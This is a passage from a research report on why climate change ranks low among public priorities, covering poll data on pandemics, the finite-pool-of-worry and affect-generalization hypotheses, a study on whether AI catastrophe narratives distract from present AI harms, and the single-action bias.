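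The best-supported of these explanations is that climate change competes with problems people feel every week, because this fits both the American figures and those from other countries, and applies even to people who fully accept the danger. Party identity has the next best support, but it explains only ratings, and only where parties have split over the issue. The evidence for the other explanations comes mostly from single surveys, which can show that two attitudes occur together but not that one causes the other.

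### When climate ranks near the top

A large minority can be committed to an issue that ranks low on average. The United States has about 174 million registered voters, and 35% of them is about 61 million people. Among liberal Democrats, 84% want global warming to be a high or very high priority for the president and Congress, and 23% say they have contacted officials about it in the past year. In April 2022, liberal Democrats ranked global warming third among 29 voting issues and environmental protection first.

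Climate change can also rank near the top because of how a question is worded, as it did when Yeager and colleagues asked about the world's future. GlobeScan's *Climate Change, Conflict, and Poverty* (2026) lists climate change among the three threats that people in its international survey consider most urgent, but they were asked about global problems.

In some years, though, climate has ranked high even on ordinary questions about current issues. In spring 2019, during the school strikes for the climate, 22% of EU citizens told Eurobarometer that climate change was one of the two most important issues facing the EU, second only to immigration at 34%. In Britain, the polling company Ipsos asks people each month to name the important issues facing the country, without showing them a list. In November 2021, when Glasgow hosted the United Nations climate summit, 40% named climate change, pollution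 or the environment, more than named any other issue. Far fewer did so a year later, when energy bills had risen sharply. Britons are unlikely to have changed their minds that quickly about whether climate change is real, so the rise and fall probably reflect how much attention it was getting and what other problems the country faced.

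## Pandemics: a priority during the outbreak and not after it

Disease has moved up and down Americans' list of problems much faster than climate change. Gallup found that 13% of US adults named the coronavirus as the country's most important problem in March 2020, and 45% did in the first half of April. The share had fallen to 3% by March 2022, and in 2026 it has stayed below 0.5%. Yet most Americans worry that another pandemic will come in their lifetime.

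### The coronavirus in Gallup's polls

Ebola had earlier produced a much smaller rise and fall. Gallup's *Ebola Debuts on Americans' List of Top U.S. Problems* reports that the virus first entered the top ten U.S. problems in October 2014, soon after doctors diagnosed the first U.S. case. That month 5% named disease, and in November 2% named Ebola. Gallup (2014) suggests people may have come to see the threat as less severe.

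The 45% who named disease in April 2020 were nearly as large a share as the 46% who named terrorism a month after the September 11 attacks in 2001, but a smaller share than the 58% who named the economy in November 2008. Only 9% named the economy or jobs that month, although unemployment was soaring and seven in ten Americans thought the country was in a recession or depression. The table below shows Gallup's figures for disease from April 2020 on, next to those for the environment, the category that includes climate change.

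| Date | Circumstances | Disease | Environment |
|---|---|---|---|
| April 2020 | Stay-at-home orders in many states | 45% | 3% or less |
| January 2021 | Start of vaccination, attack on the US Capitol | 22% | 2% or less |
| April 2021 | Millions of vaccinations a day | 20% | 3% |
| July 2021 | Most adults vaccinated | 12% | 5% |
| August 2021 | New variants spreading | 26% | 3% |
| November 2021 | Inflation rising | 13% | 4% |
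| January 2022 | Omicron variant spreading | 20% | 2% |
| March 2022 | Highest inflation in 40 years, war in Ukraine | 3% | Under 3% |
| July 2026 | Large Ebola outbreak in Africa | Under 0.5% | 1% |

The share had already fallen to 8% in June 2021, when new cases and deaths were at their lowest of the pandemic, according to Gallup's *Inflation Dominates Americans' Economic Concerns in March* (2022). It had more than tripled by August. The last big fall, from 20% to 3%, took only two months.

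Gallup (2026) reports that 1% of respondents mentioned disease in December 2025, but fewer than 0.5% did in each month from January to September 2026, and none did in March or April. The category now covers cancer as well as viruses, so the share who had a pandemic in mind was probably even smaller.

Other question formats show the same collapse. When Research!America asked people to choose the three most serious issues from a list, 52% chose COVID-19 in 2022, 20% in 2023 and 3% in 2026. The virus stayed at the top for longer outside the United States. Ipsos' *35% say that Coronavirus is one of the biggest issues* (2022) reports that it was the leading worry across the countries surveyed that January, and that 58% chose it in South Korea. By then, more people in the United States were naming the government than the virus.

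### How many people expect another pandemic

Concern about a future pandemic is widespread. In February 2025, 58% of Americans told Gallup they were worried that there would be another global pandemic in their lifetime, although only 16% were very worried. Research!America's *How concerned are you that there will be another pandemic* (2026), which used a differently worded question, found that 72% were at least somewhat concerned, including 30% who were very concerned.

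YouGov found in April 2025 that 70% of respondents thought a widespread outbreak of a new infectious disease in the United States was likely within ten years, and half of those thought it very likely. In the same poll, 73% called infectious diseases such as measles a serious problem for the country.

In June 2026, 40% of Americans said their government was less prepared for a pandemic than in 2020, up from 26% in January 2025, according to KFF (2026), an American health policy organization. Another 34% said it was more prepared, and about a quarter saw no difference.

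Nearly everyone supports disease prevention when they don't have to weigh it against other priorities. In Research!America's *This year marks the United States' 250th birthday* (2026), 65% of respondents called disease prevention and control a very important national priority for the next 50 years, and another 30% called it somewhat important. But the question was about the long term, so respondents could give either answer without ever naming disease as a problem the country has today.

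### The cycle of panic and neglect

Public health experts often describe pandemic policy as a cycle of panic and neglect. An outbreak disrupts daily life, people demand action, and governments respond with emergency money and new institutions. Then cases fall and attention moves elsewhere, even though the chance of a different outbreak may be as high as before.

Pandemic preparedness is neglected between outbreaks because laboratories, stockpiles and trained staff cost money every year, and when they succeed the public sees nothing happen. Voters also tend to reward disaster relief more than prevention. Legislators therefore have little reason to replace emergency funds when these run out, and capacity declines until the next outbreak reveals the shortages.

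The years around the West African Ebola epidemic fit this description fairly well. In 2018 the World Health Organization (WHO) and the World Bank set up the Global Preparedness Monitoring Board (GPMB), an independent group that assesses how ready the world is for health emergencies. In September 2019, months before the coronavirus began spreading, the board's first report warned that the world was not prepared, as CIDRAP's *Report proposes new framework to prepare for future pandemics* recounts.

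After COVID-19, WHO's member states adopted the first Pandemic Agreement, a legally binding treaty, on 20 May 2025. They did not finish an important annex, under which countries would quickly share dangerous pathogens and their genetic data and get fair access to the resulting vaccines, tests and treatments. Health Policy Watch's *Pandemic Agreement Negotiator Warns Against Losing Momentum* (2026) reported in September that one of the agreement's architects feared further delay. Two months later, according to WHO's *Member States reiterate commitment to finalize Pandemic Agreement PABS Annex* (2026), governments were aiming to finalize the annex by May 2027.

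Funding has fallen more clearly. American states and localities have lost about $11.4 billion in pandemic funding since the start of 2025, according to *Experts Sound the Alarm* (Abramsky, 2026). The federal government also dissolved USAID, its foreign aid agency, and cut public health programs at home. These cuts came as the United States faced its most severe flu season in nearly a decade, growing measles outbreaks and continued bird flu in 2025, according to *Ready or Not 2026* (2026) by Trust for America's Health (TFAH), a public health advocacy group. TFAH blames both the recent disruption and chronic underinvestment for weakening the public health system.

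The GPMB published its last report, *The world is on the edge of even greater pandemic damage*, in May 2026 and will close by the end of the year. The report concludes that the world is not safer from pandemics than it was a decade ago. New initiatives have improved some parts of preparedness, but growing travel, ecological disruption and geopolitical division have offset the gains, and development aid is falling to levels last seen in 2009. The board recommends a permanent monitoring body. Its own closure may have influenced that recommendation, but some of its evidence is easy to check. For example, vaccines for mpox, a viral disease that caused an international emergency after COVID-19, took almost two years to reach affected low-income countries, compared with 17 months for COVID-19 vaccines.

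The word "neglect" doesn't fit all of this. Diplomats adopted the Pandemic Agreement more than three years after the share of Americans naming the coronavirus fell to 3%, so official work can outlast public attention. The United States also promised $270 million for the 2026 Ebola response. A new administration made the largest recent cuts as part of a broader change in health and aid policy. Low public priority may have made those cuts politically easy, but the timing of the cuts doesn't show that low priority caused them.

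### Belief, present harm and the comparison with climate change

People rate infectious diseases and climate change as about equally serious. In YouGov's poll, 38% called infectious diseases a very serious problem for the United States. A year later, 39% called climate change a very big problem, according to Pew Research Center's *Money in politics, health care affordability rank as top national problems* (2026). But when Gallup asked people to name a problem themselves between July 2021 and January 2022, 12% to 26% named disease and only 2% to 5% named the environment.

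Changes in belief cannot explain these swings. Mentions of the coronavirus fell by 17 percentage points between January and March 2022, and few Americans can have stopped believing in it in that time. The harm it was doing changed much faster than belief in it. In Wlezien's terms, a gap opened within weeks in 2020 between what people wanted and what they had, then narrowed and widened again with each wave.

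People also seem to make disease a priority only when the harm is near them. In May 2026, authorities confirmed an Ebola outbreak centered in the Democratic Republic of the Congo. By July it had caused more than 2,000 cases and 750 deaths, making it the third largest on record. Still, less than 0.5% of respondents named disease in Gallup's poll, or fewer than six people in a sample of 1,200. And 39% of Americans told KFF they weren't sure whether their government was doing enough to keep Ebola out of the country.

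A pandemic can close most of a country's schools and offices in the same month. Climate change also does harm now, but its damage is spread over many years and places, and people often experience it as a heat wave or a higher bill. That may be why its rank in the United States stays low and fairly steady, although it jumped in Britain during the Glasgow summit.

Similarly, a new epidemic seems to rise quickly on the public's list of health problems and then fade, while a disease that does much the same damage every year seems to keep a steady place. When Gallup first asked Americans to name the country's top *health* problem, 68% said AIDS, but hardly anyone did by 2014. In November 2014, 17% said Ebola. Cancer has rarely come first, but at least 10% have named it in almost every survey.

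Belief may still matter, because most people may need to believe in a danger before its harm changes their priorities. In early 2020 people learned that the virus was dangerous at about the same time as it began to disrupt their lives, so the polls can't separate the effect of belief from the effect of disruption. But when there is no outbreak at home, believing that another pandemic is coming seems to raise its rank very little. Ruth could well have named the coronavirus in April 2020 and her rent in 2026, while expecting another pandemic the whole time.

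### Vaccines, fatigue and party conflict

Few people name disease, and the fall after 2020 has several better explanations than forgetting. Most people remember the pandemic well enough. In February 2025, 72% told Gallup they had caught COVID-19 at some point, 41% said the pandemic was not over, and 40% said their lives would never return to normal.

Vaccines may account for part of the decline in 2021. Mentions of the coronavirus fell by 11 percentage points in January, as the rollout began, and Gallup's *Americans' Concern Grows About Government, National Discord* (2021) names the vaccines as a possible reason. But the share naming the government also rose that month, from 20% to 29%, after rioters attacked the Capitol. In April, Gallup (2021) again linked fewer mentions to satisfaction with the rollout and less worry about infection.

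But mentions rose twice after vaccines became widely available, in August 2021 and January 2022, as new variants spread. Vaccination therefore seems to have lowered the virus's rank mainly by reducing the harm people saw or expected. Vaccination cannot explain why so few people name pandemics now, because a COVID-19 vaccine does little to reassure people about the new disease that 70% of Americans expect.

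People might also have thought that the government had solved the problem. Pax sapiens, a group that advocates for preparedness, found in its *National Poll on American Attitudes Toward U.S. Government Investments in Pandemic Preparedness* (2023) that 49% said the country was more prepared than before COVID-19. If such confidence kept disease off the list, disease should have risen on it as confidence fell. KFF found that the share who think the country is less prepared than in 2020 rose 14 points between January 2025 and June 2026, but disease stayed at or below 1% in every Gallup reading from November 2025 on.

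Fatigue is harder to rule out. Later waves brought lower peaks, from 45% in April 2020 to 26% in August 2021 and 20% in January 2022. AP-NORC's *Inflation up, virus down as priorities in US* found that 37% of Americans put the virus among their top five priorities for the government in early December 2021, down from 53% a year earlier, even though worry about it was rising again. People may have grown tired of the subject, but vaccines had also made infection less dangerous, and prices were rising quickly.

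Worry about infection gives a better test. In June 2021, 17% of Americans were worried about catching COVID-19, and 8% named it as the country's most important problem. In February 2025, 21% were worried, but in the Gallup readings that began that November, no more than 1% named any disease. Similar levels of worry now seem to produce far fewer mentions. This is consistent with fatigue, but also with a simpler explanation, that people still dislike the risk of infection but no longer see it as a national emergency.

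**Party conflict** affected how often people named the virus during the pandemic but explains little of its low rank today. At the April 2020 peak, Gallup found no notable difference between the parties. By July a gap had opened, and Gallup (2020) reports that a new rise in mentions came almost entirely from Democrats, whose share went up 14 points to 38%. In December, 50% of Democrats and 20% of Republicans named the coronavirus, presumably because they disagreed about how serious the pandemic was and what the government should do.

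Democrats were also more likely than Republicans to worry about another pandemic (78% against 34% in February 2025). Views of preparedness seem to depend on who is in office. In January 2025, shortly before Donald Trump returned to the presidency, 27% of each party said the government was less prepared than in 2020. By June 2026, 67% of Democrats and 14% of Republicans said so.

Party conflict does not seem to be keeping disease off the list, because Democrats rarely name it either. Even if every mention of disease in Gallup's July 2026 poll had come from a Democrat, fewer than 2% of Democrats would have named it.

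Other news may have sped up the final fall. Between February and March 2022, mentions of the coronavirus dropped by 10 percentage points, while mentions of inflation and of the conflict between Russia and Ukraine each rose by 7. Gallup accepts more than one answer, so people could have added these problems without dropping the coronavirus. The Omicron wave was also ending, so it is hard to tell from these figures whether other worries displaced the virus. Researchers have tested this more directly with surveys from the pandemic.

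## The finite pool of worry

The finite-pool-of-worry hypothesis may explain why new problems push old ones down the public's list of priorities. It holds that people have a limited capacity for worry, so more worry about one threat means less about others. Each new crisis would then make people less worried about climate change, whatever they believed about its risks. A related but more modest hypothesis, the finite pool of attention, holds that attention to one threat displaces attention to others, even if worry does not fall.

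### Where the idea came from

Linville and Fischer (1991) studied whether people prefer to combine emotional events or keep them apart. They proposed that people have limited but renewable emotional resources for coping, and therefore prefer to spread such events over time. For example, someone expecting a tax bill and bad exam results would rather not hear about both on the same day. *Lost in between crises* (Ekinci and Van Lange, 2023) cites this work for the idea that worry is a limited resource. But coping with two pieces of bad news in a day is very different from worrying about the economy and the climate over several years, especially if the resources renew themselves.

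The psychologist Elke Weber applied the idea to public risks. *The Role of Climate Perceptions, Expectations, and Forecasts in Farmer Decision Making* (Hansen, Marx and Weber, 2004) reports a test of it on 14 farmers in the Argentine Pampas. The farmers made planting decisions for an imaginary farm, first with only past climate records and then with a forecast of a very dry spring. Everything else about the farm stayed the same. Each time, they rated four worries from 0 to 10.

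| Average worry among the 14 farmers | Past records only | Dry spring forecast |
|---|---|---|
| Political situation | 8.6 | 8.1 |
| Weather and climate | 7.5 | 8.4 |
| Prices of farm inputs | 4.7 | 6.5 |
| Crop prices at harvest | 8.1 | 8.3 |
| Sum of the four | 28.9 | 31.3 |

Farmers came to worry more about the climate and less about politics, although the political risk had not changed. Hansen and colleagues saw this as some evidence of a finite pool of worry. They also found that farmers who worried more about politics tended to worry less about the climate (correlations of −0.50 and −0.47).

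The same table contains evidence against a fixed pool. The four ratings have a higher total in the second column than in the first, and worry about input prices rose by twice as much as worry about the climate. The evidence for displacement is also weak. The fall in political worry was significant only at the 10% level, and with 14 people neither correlation would pass the usual 5% test. Every farmer saw the dry forecast second, so the fall could have come from answering the same question twice.

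Weber set out the hypothesis more fully in a 2006 article on why global warming does not yet scare people. *There's been a shift in how we think about climate change*, published on climate.org, credits her with coining the phrase that year, though it already appears in the report on the farmers. The article also predicted that immediate threats should cause more concern than threats with distant or obscure consequences, as Gregersen, Doran and colleagues (2022) explain in *Did concern about COVID-19 drain from a 'finite pool of worry'*. If so, climate change would usually worry people less than a pandemic or a recession.

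### What the hypothesis predicts

In its strictest form, the hypothesis is that a person's worries always add up to the same total:

*w*₁ + *w*₂ + … + *w*ₙ = *W*

Each *w* is the person's worry about one threat, and *W* is the size of the pool. If worry about one threat rises by 3 points, worry about the others must fall by a total of 3 points.

Suppose a voter named Owen rates his worry about climate change at 6 out of 10 and his worry about money at 4. Then a dangerous virus arrives, and he rates his worry about it at 8. The table shows his three worries if the total can grow, and if his pool of worry is fixed at 10 and the other two shrink proportionally to make room for the virus.

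| Owen's worries | Before the virus | After, if worry can grow | After, if the pool is fixed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Climate change | 6 | 6 | 1.2 |
| Money | 4 | 4 | 0.8 |
| The virus | 0 | 8 | 8 |
| Total | 10 | 18 | 10 |
| Climate's share of the total | 60% | 33% | 12% |
| Problem he names first | Climate change | The virus | The virus |

If his total worry can grow, Owen is as worried about the climate as before, but it makes up a smaller share of his worries. Whether or not his worry can grow, he stops naming climate change first when asked to rank issues, so a fall in an issue's rank cannot show whether worry is limited. His attention to climate change could also fall in either case. If he reads the news for half an hour a day, the minutes he spends on the virus have to come from something else.

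A good test therefore measures the same people's worry about each threat before and after a new one appears. If worry about the new threat rises and worry about the old ones stays the same, the strict hypothesis is wrong. A fall in the old worries would not confirm it by itself, because something else could have caused the fall. If the hypothesis is right, the old worries should also fall most among the people whose worry about the new threat rose most.

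Surveys taken at a single moment are less useful for testing whether worry is finite, because some people worry more than others about everything. If Ann has a pool of 20 units of worry and Ben has a pool of 8, and each divides it equally between the climate and the virus, Ann will be more worried than Ben about both. In a survey of many such people, those more worried about one threat would also be more worried about the other, even though each person's pool was fixed.

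In a looser version of the hypothesis, people have a maximum amount of worry but usually stay below it. This version is more plausible but much harder to refute. If someone's worry about the climate does not fall during a pandemic, a defender can answer that the person had not reached their maximum. To rule that out, researchers would need a separate measure of how much a person can worry.

### Why the recession studies disagree

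The recession after the 2008 financial crisis gave researchers an early chance to test the idea on whole countries. According to Pew figures that Ekinci and Van Lange cite, the share of Americans who considered climate change a very serious problem fell from 47% in 2006 to 35% in 2009. Kahn and Kotchen (2011) and Scruggs and Benegal (2012) argued that economic downturns reduce concern about the climate. Mildenberger and Leiserowitz (2017) found little support for this when they followed the same people over time.

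Beiser-McGrath (2022) observes in *COVID-19 led to a decline in climate and environmental concern* that studies of changes within individuals typically find no effect from an economic downturn. Following the same people over time removes the influence of everything about them that stays constant, such as upbringing or a general tendency to worry. It also lets researchers check whether the people whose finances worsened are the ones who changed their minds.

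Comparisons of national averages from different years are less reliable, because other things change along with the economy. If a party's leaders start to question climate science in the same year that unemployment rises, their supporters may become less concerned because of what the leaders said, but anyone looking only at the averages might blame the recession. Ekinci and Van Lange, citing Mildenberger and Leiserowitz, note that changing political cues could explain the American decline.

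Studies that follow individuals can miss a real effect when they compare people who lost their jobs with people who kept them. If bad economic news lowers everyone's concern by the same amount, the two groups will look no different. Another possible reason for the null results, according to Beiser-McGrath, is that the downturns in these studies were too small to change people's priorities.

The studies also differ in what they count as concern. In Britain, Lorraine Whitmarsh found that the recession displaced concern about climate change, and that people expressed this shift "through doubt about the reality or severity of the issue." In this report's terms, that doubt is a change in belief, and a person can become less sure that a danger is real without having run out of worry.

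### The pandemic as a test

COVID-19 was a better test than the recession because it arrived suddenly, frightened people in many countries at once, and had no direct connection with climate policy. Several research teams had also surveyed large groups of people about climate change shortly before the pandemic, and could survey the same people again.

Concern about climate change hardly changed in the UK early in the COVID-19 pandemic. *Effect of “finite pool of worry” and COVID-19 on UK climate change perceptions* (Evensen, Whitmarsh and colleagues, 2021) surveyed 2,777 UK residents in April 2019 and 1,858 of them again in June 2020, three months into a strict lockdown. Answers to three of the four questions about how serious climate change was did not change significantly. Ratings of its seriousness for "you and your family" fell by 0.10 on a five-point scale. People also became very slightly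 more convinced that climate change is real and that humans cause it.

However, these questions measure belief more than worry, and Evensen and colleagues call for measures closer to emotion. The 14 months between their surveys also included the school strikes for the climate, the Extinction Rebellion protests and the Australian wildfires, which could have raised concern while the virus lowered it. Evensen and colleagues doubt this, because whether people had heard of these events was unrelated to changes in how serious they thought climate change was.

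Gregersen and colleagues analyzed the answers of 7,998 people who told the Norwegian Citizen Panel how worried they were about climate change in both January 2020 and January 2021. Worry fell a little. In the full samples for the two years, which include people who answered only once, the average went from 3.48 to 3.39 on a five-point scale. The fall was statistically significant among people born before 1980 but not among younger people.

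When Thea Gregersen first described the panel's results in 2021, she suggested that the oldest Norwegians might have "used up their quota of worries on the pandemic," as *Older people are less worried about climate change than before the pandemic* reported in Science Norway. The later analysis did not support this. Among 2,065 people who were also asked how much they worried about catching the coronavirus or about a family member catching it, climate worry had not fallen more in those who worried more about infection. Younger people, whose climate worry held steady, were about as worried about the virus as most older people.

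This is close to the right test of the hypothesis, and the result counts against it, though not decisively. Few Norwegians were very worried about catching the virus themselves, so there may have been little new worry to displace existing worries. The researchers asked about infection only once, ten months into the pandemic, and their analysis doesn't cover worries about jobs or loneliness.

The **priority** people gave the environment did fall. Beiser-McGrath used the British Election Study, which surveyed the same large panel in November 2019 and June 2020. On a scale from 0 (full priority for economic growth) to 10 (full priority for protecting the environment), the average answer moved about a quarter of a point toward growth. The share naming climate change or the environment as the most important issue fell by about 1 percentage point.

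His second survey was conducted in the same month and country as the one by Evensen and colleagues. The two results are compatible if "concern" means something different in each. Britons considered climate change about as serious as they had before the pandemic, but were slightly less likely to put it first, which is the pattern in the middle column of Owen's table. When Evensen and colleagues asked which was the bigger threat to the future of the UK, 43% said COVID-19 and 42% said climate change. For the world, 55% said climate change and 33% said COVID-19.

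Beiser-McGrath concludes that the pandemic caused the drop in priority, but that follows only if nothing else changed people's answers in those seven months. Britain was starting a general election campaign in November 2019, which could have affected the issues people named. His results for different groups also only partly fit the idea of a limited pool of worry. People who had felt secure about their living costs and then became very worried about them moved strongly toward growth, as the hypothesis predicts. But people who were unemployed both before and during the outbreak moved toward the environment. He suggests that the main cause was fear of losing what one already has, since those in hardship throughout did not react the same way.

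**Attention** fell much further than either. Spisak, State and colleagues (2022), in *Large-scale decrease in the social salience of climate change*, examined all the links Americans shared on Facebook between August 2019 and December 2020. They found that people shared 80% fewer links about climate change as the virus spread in spring 2020. Sharing recovered briefly that autumn, during record wildfires and droughts, and then fell again.

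Evensen and colleagues found a similar drop on Twitter. Among tweets from identifiable places in the UK, the share containing the word "climate" fell from 0.145% in the year before the pandemic reached Britain in force to 0.064% between March and August 2020. A share can fall just because people tweet more about other things, but the worldwide number of climate tweets also fell, from 8 million in 2019 to 5.6 million in 2020 and 5.3 million in 2021, according to TBR News Media's *COVID woes reduced the level of climate change concerns, SBU study says*.

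Sisco, Constantino and colleagues, including Weber, made the most direct comparison in *Examining evidence for the Finite Pool of Worry* (2023). They tracked attention and worry separately in the United States, Italy and China, using surveys, tweets and news coverage. As attention to COVID-19 and worry about it increased, attention to climate change decreased, but worry about climate change did not. A large survey that followed the same Americans over time gave the same result. Sisco and colleagues conclude that there may be a finite pool of attention, but that evidence for a finite pool of worry is limited.

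### The dispute over tweets

Two studies of Twitter reach a different conclusion about worry. *COVID-19, climate change, and the finite pool of worry* (Smirnov and Hsieh, 2022), the source of the yearly counts above, also examined what people wrote. On days with more COVID-19 cases and deaths, people tweeted less about climate change, and their tweets about it expressed less fear and anger. Limited attention alone would explain the drop in tweets, but it gives no obvious reason for the remaining tweets to be calmer.

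*Finite pool of worry and emotions in climate change tweets during COVID-19* (2025) repeats the analysis with nearly 24 million tweets from 2018 to 2022. It uses three standard word lists to score the emotion in each tweet, and controls for media coverage of the climate, hurricanes, wildfires and the 2020 presidential election. Negative emotions again declined when COVID-19 surged. The link was strongest in 2020 and weakened in each of the next two years.

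These results are the best recent evidence for a finite pool of worry, but they describe tweets rather than people. Imagined numbers show why this matters. If a thousand frightened people and a thousand calm ones regularly tweet about the climate, and half of the frightened group switch to tweeting about the virus when it surges, the average climate tweet becomes calmer even though nobody has become less afraid of climate change. Surveys that question the same people twice avoid this problem, and they show little or no change in worry.

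If worry had a permanent limit, the effect should not have weakened in 2021 and 2022 while people were still worried about the virus. They may no longer have been worried, or the virus may have become less absorbing as a subject. The weakening would also fit Linville and Fischer's idea of renewable resources, since a shock could use up people's capacity temporarily.

### When worry spreads

The main alternative to the finite pool of worry is the affect-generalization hypothesis, which holds that worry about one threat makes people more worried about others. Ekinci and Van Lange trace it to Johnson and Tversky (1983), who found that the perceived risk of one threat can carry over to others. During a pandemic, the finite pool hypothesis predicts that worry about climate change will fall, while the affect-generalization hypothesis predicts that it will rise.

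*Climate change worry in the times of the COVID-19 pandemic* (Stefkovics, Ágoston and colleagues, 2024) used two large European surveys and found that concern about climate change rose in several countries during the pandemic. In Norway, people who worried more about infection also tended to worry slightly more about the climate. That correlation is weak evidence that worry spreads from one risk to the other, for the reason Ann and Ben illustrate. Sisco and colleagues considered whether the two worries rose together because people see COVID-19 and climate change as related, and found that this did not fully explain the pattern.

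In Ukraine, the most extreme case, the people most affected by the war were more worried about climate-related weather, the opposite of what a finite pool of worry would predict. *Beyond the finite pool of worry* (Błaszczyk and Dyczek, 2025) analyzed telephone interviews with 2,014 Ukrainians in the autumn of 2023, more than a year and a half into the full-scale Russian invasion. Of those who said the war had changed their life completely, 56% were highly worried about suffering from climate-related weather in the next three years, compared with 44% of those who reported a relatively low impact. After adjustment for age, sex and region, the odds of high rather than low concern were 2.35 times as great in the group most affected by the war.

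People who said the war had affected their lives significantly, but not completely, did not differ reliably in worry from those who reported a low impact. Błaszczyk and Dyczek suggest that only a severe crisis shakes people's sense of security enough to make other dangers feel closer. Another possibility is that some people choose the end of any scale they are offered, whether they are rating the war's impact or their worry. Błaszczyk and Dyczek interviewed everyone once and had no figures from before the war, so they could not see whether anybody's worry had changed. They also point out that Ukrainians may not separate climate change from the environmental damage of the war itself.

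Experiments can get around this problem by randomly assigning who thinks about the crisis. In May 2021, Ekinci and Van Lange had 402 British adults read about either the threats posed by COVID-19 or the history of doors. The COVID-19 text made people more anxious but did not change their environmental behavior or intentions. A companion experiment on helping refugees gave the same result. These findings give little support to either hypothesis, because the experiments measured what people were willing to do rather than how much they worried about the climate, and a short text can have added little to what people had already lived through.

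Reminders of a crisis did reduce support for climate policy in an experiment by Genschel and colleagues, which Błaszczyk and Dyczek describe. Europeans were less supportive when the question mentioned COVID-19 or Russian aggression than when it dealt with the climate alone. In another experiment, Rinscheid and Koos found that the war in Ukraine did not make Germans less willing to support climate action. A limit on attention would explain the first result even if people were as worried about the climate as before, since reading about a war draws their attention to it.

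### Attention is scarcer than worry

The strict version of the hypothesis, that people's worries add up to a constant, is almost certainly wrong. A new threat can increase total worry, as it did even among the 14 farmers. The looser version could still be right for some people at some times. A study by Nakayachi and colleagues found that after the 2011 earthquake and nuclear accident in Japan, people were more anxious about some hazards and less anxious about others, including global warming and food additives. But the declines in the British and Norwegian panels were about a tenth of a point on five-point scales, and the Norwegian study found no link between the decline and worry about the virus.

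The evidence for limited attention is much stronger, though some limit is inevitable because days and news broadcasts have fixed lengths. The studies show that the effect can be large, with a new threat displacing more than half of the public discussion of an old one within weeks, while the same people still rate the old threat about as serious as before.

People can also demote an issue on purpose. *Cross-crisis effects of COVID-19 on air pollution risk perception and mental stress* discusses "rational prioritization," in which people facing several threats at once weigh them and put the slow-moving ones aside for a while. Wlezien's account of the most important problem implies the same.

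A long loss of attention could still reduce worry. The psychologist Leaf Van Boven and his colleagues found that directing people's attention to an environmental risk, even for a moment, made it seem more frightening and more worth reducing than risks they were not attending to, according to CU Boulder. If this effect also holds over years, worry should slowly decline as attention does. The pandemic panels cover only 7 to 14 months, which is too short to tell. Gallup's longer series on Americans' worry about global warming shows no lasting decline over the past decade.

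People's views can still change after their worry has held steady through one crisis. Evensen and colleagues suggested that climate change might have become a "permanent member" of many Britons' pool of worry. Since then, Britons' sense of urgency about reaching net zero emissions has fallen sharply, and so has their support for climate policies, according to Ipsos' *UK’s sense of urgency on net zero and support for climate policies*. Urgency and policy support differ from worry, but they are closer to what politicians respond to.

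### Does talk of AI catastrophe distract from present harms?

People who study the risks of AI are divided over a version of the same argument, in which concern about one AI risk displaces concern about another. Some critics say that warnings about AI escaping human control and causing a catastrophe draw concern away from harms AI already causes, such as biased decisions, misinformation and fake pornography. Hoes and Gilardi (2025) tested this claim in *Existential risk narratives about AI do not distract from its immediate harms*, using three experiments on a total of 10,800 people in the United States and Britain.

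Participants were randomly assigned to one of four groups. Three groups saw five news headlines with short introductions, all about either catastrophic risks from AI, its immediate harms or its benefits. A control group saw no headlines. Across the experiments, participants then rated whether AI could cause various outcomes, how likely these were in the next ten years and how great their impact would be.

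The catastrophic headlines raised people's ratings of AI's capability to cause a catastrophe by 0.28 points on a five-point scale in the first experiment and 0.25 in the third. They did not consistently lower the ratings of immediate harms, and in the first experiment they raised AI's perceived capability to cause such harms by 0.18 points. The only result suggesting that the headlines distracted people from immediate harms came from the second experiment, where the perceived impact of those harms fell by 0.42 points on a ten-point scale. That fall narrowly missed significance after correction for multiple tests (p = 0.051), and it did not recur in the third experiment, which had 4,800 participants. People considered immediate harms more likely than catastrophic ones whichever headlines they saw.

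Hoes and Gilardi therefore give good reason to doubt that reading about an AI catastrophe makes people take present harms less seriously. Like other studies that ask people to rate one issue at a time, theirs does not show which risk people want the government to deal with first. Their main measures also capture belief more than emotion, and participants saw the headlines once, whereas the critics are worried about years of coverage.

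The critics' argument is also partly about institutions, and experiments on individuals cannot test that part. *Anthropomorphism in the age of Large Language Models* (2026) accepts that the experiments are evidence against distraction in individuals, but points out that they do not show what happens to funding, expertise and regulators' attention. It cites Domínguez Hernández and colleagues, who argue that influential agendas for governing AI can make documented harms less visible.

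*Examining Popular Arguments Against AI Existential Risk* (2025) finds largely unsupported the argument that discussion of existential risk distracts from immediate harms. Attention to immediate harms has not fallen, and in some cases it has grown alongside discussion of existential risk. But interest in AI as a whole was also growing quickly, so both subjects could gain attention even if they competed for it. Competition would be easier to see where total attention is fixed, such as in a legislative committee with time for only one AI bill.

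## The single-action bias

The single-action bias is the hypothesis that people who worry about a risk may do one thing about it, feel better and stop, even though further steps would help. It could help explain why worry so seldom leads people to demand political action. Someone frightened by a heat wave might start recycling and never write to an official. Like the finite pool of worry, the hypothesis comes from Elke Weber's research on farmers.

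### One response per farmer

In the late 1980s Weber took her first faculty job, at the University of Illinois. There she met agricultural economists who wanted to know whether local farmers thought about climate change (Roston, 2022, *Climate change measures are a lot more popular than Americans think*). Weber surveyed 48 farmers, about half of whom did not believe in global warming. She published the results in a book chapter, *Perception and expectation of climate change*, which later papers usually date to 1997 but Columbia University lists as Weber (1998).

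Some of the concerned farmers changed how they farmed, for example by irrigating. Others used the futures market to fix the price of their crops before harvest, and others lobbied the government. *Experience-Based and Description-Based Perceptions of Long-Term Risk* (Weber, 2006) reports that hardly any did more than one of these things, although a combination might have served them better.

In Roston's slightly different account, none of the farmers considered that climate change might call for several responses, and finding one they liked seemed to make them less aware of the others. A farmer who has overlooked the other options might still be worried, and a simple checklist could be enough to get him to do more, whereas one who has stopped worrying knows about them but no longer feels a need for them.

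If only about half of the 48 farmers believed in global warming, the pattern probably comes from about two dozen people. The interviews also took place when few farmers anywhere had a plan for climate change, so one response each may have been a lot by the standards of the time.

### How relief could stop people from acting

The proposed mechanism has three steps:

1. Worry about a risk prompts a person to do something about it.
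2. Doing something lowers the worry, whether or not it lowers the risk by much.
3. With less worry, the person has less reason to do anything else.

Weber compares worry to a warning flag that goes up when a person senses danger and comes down after any protective action. She suggests this served people well in the evolutionary past, when one action was usually enough to deal with a threat. It works badly for a risk that calls for several measures at once.

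Suppose that Ruth, the voter in Phoenix, has a bad summer and signs up for a renewable electricity plan. She feels she has done her part, and by October she is no longer thinking of writing to her representative. She worries less, although she believes in climate change as much as before and the plan has made no measurable difference to the heat in Phoenix.

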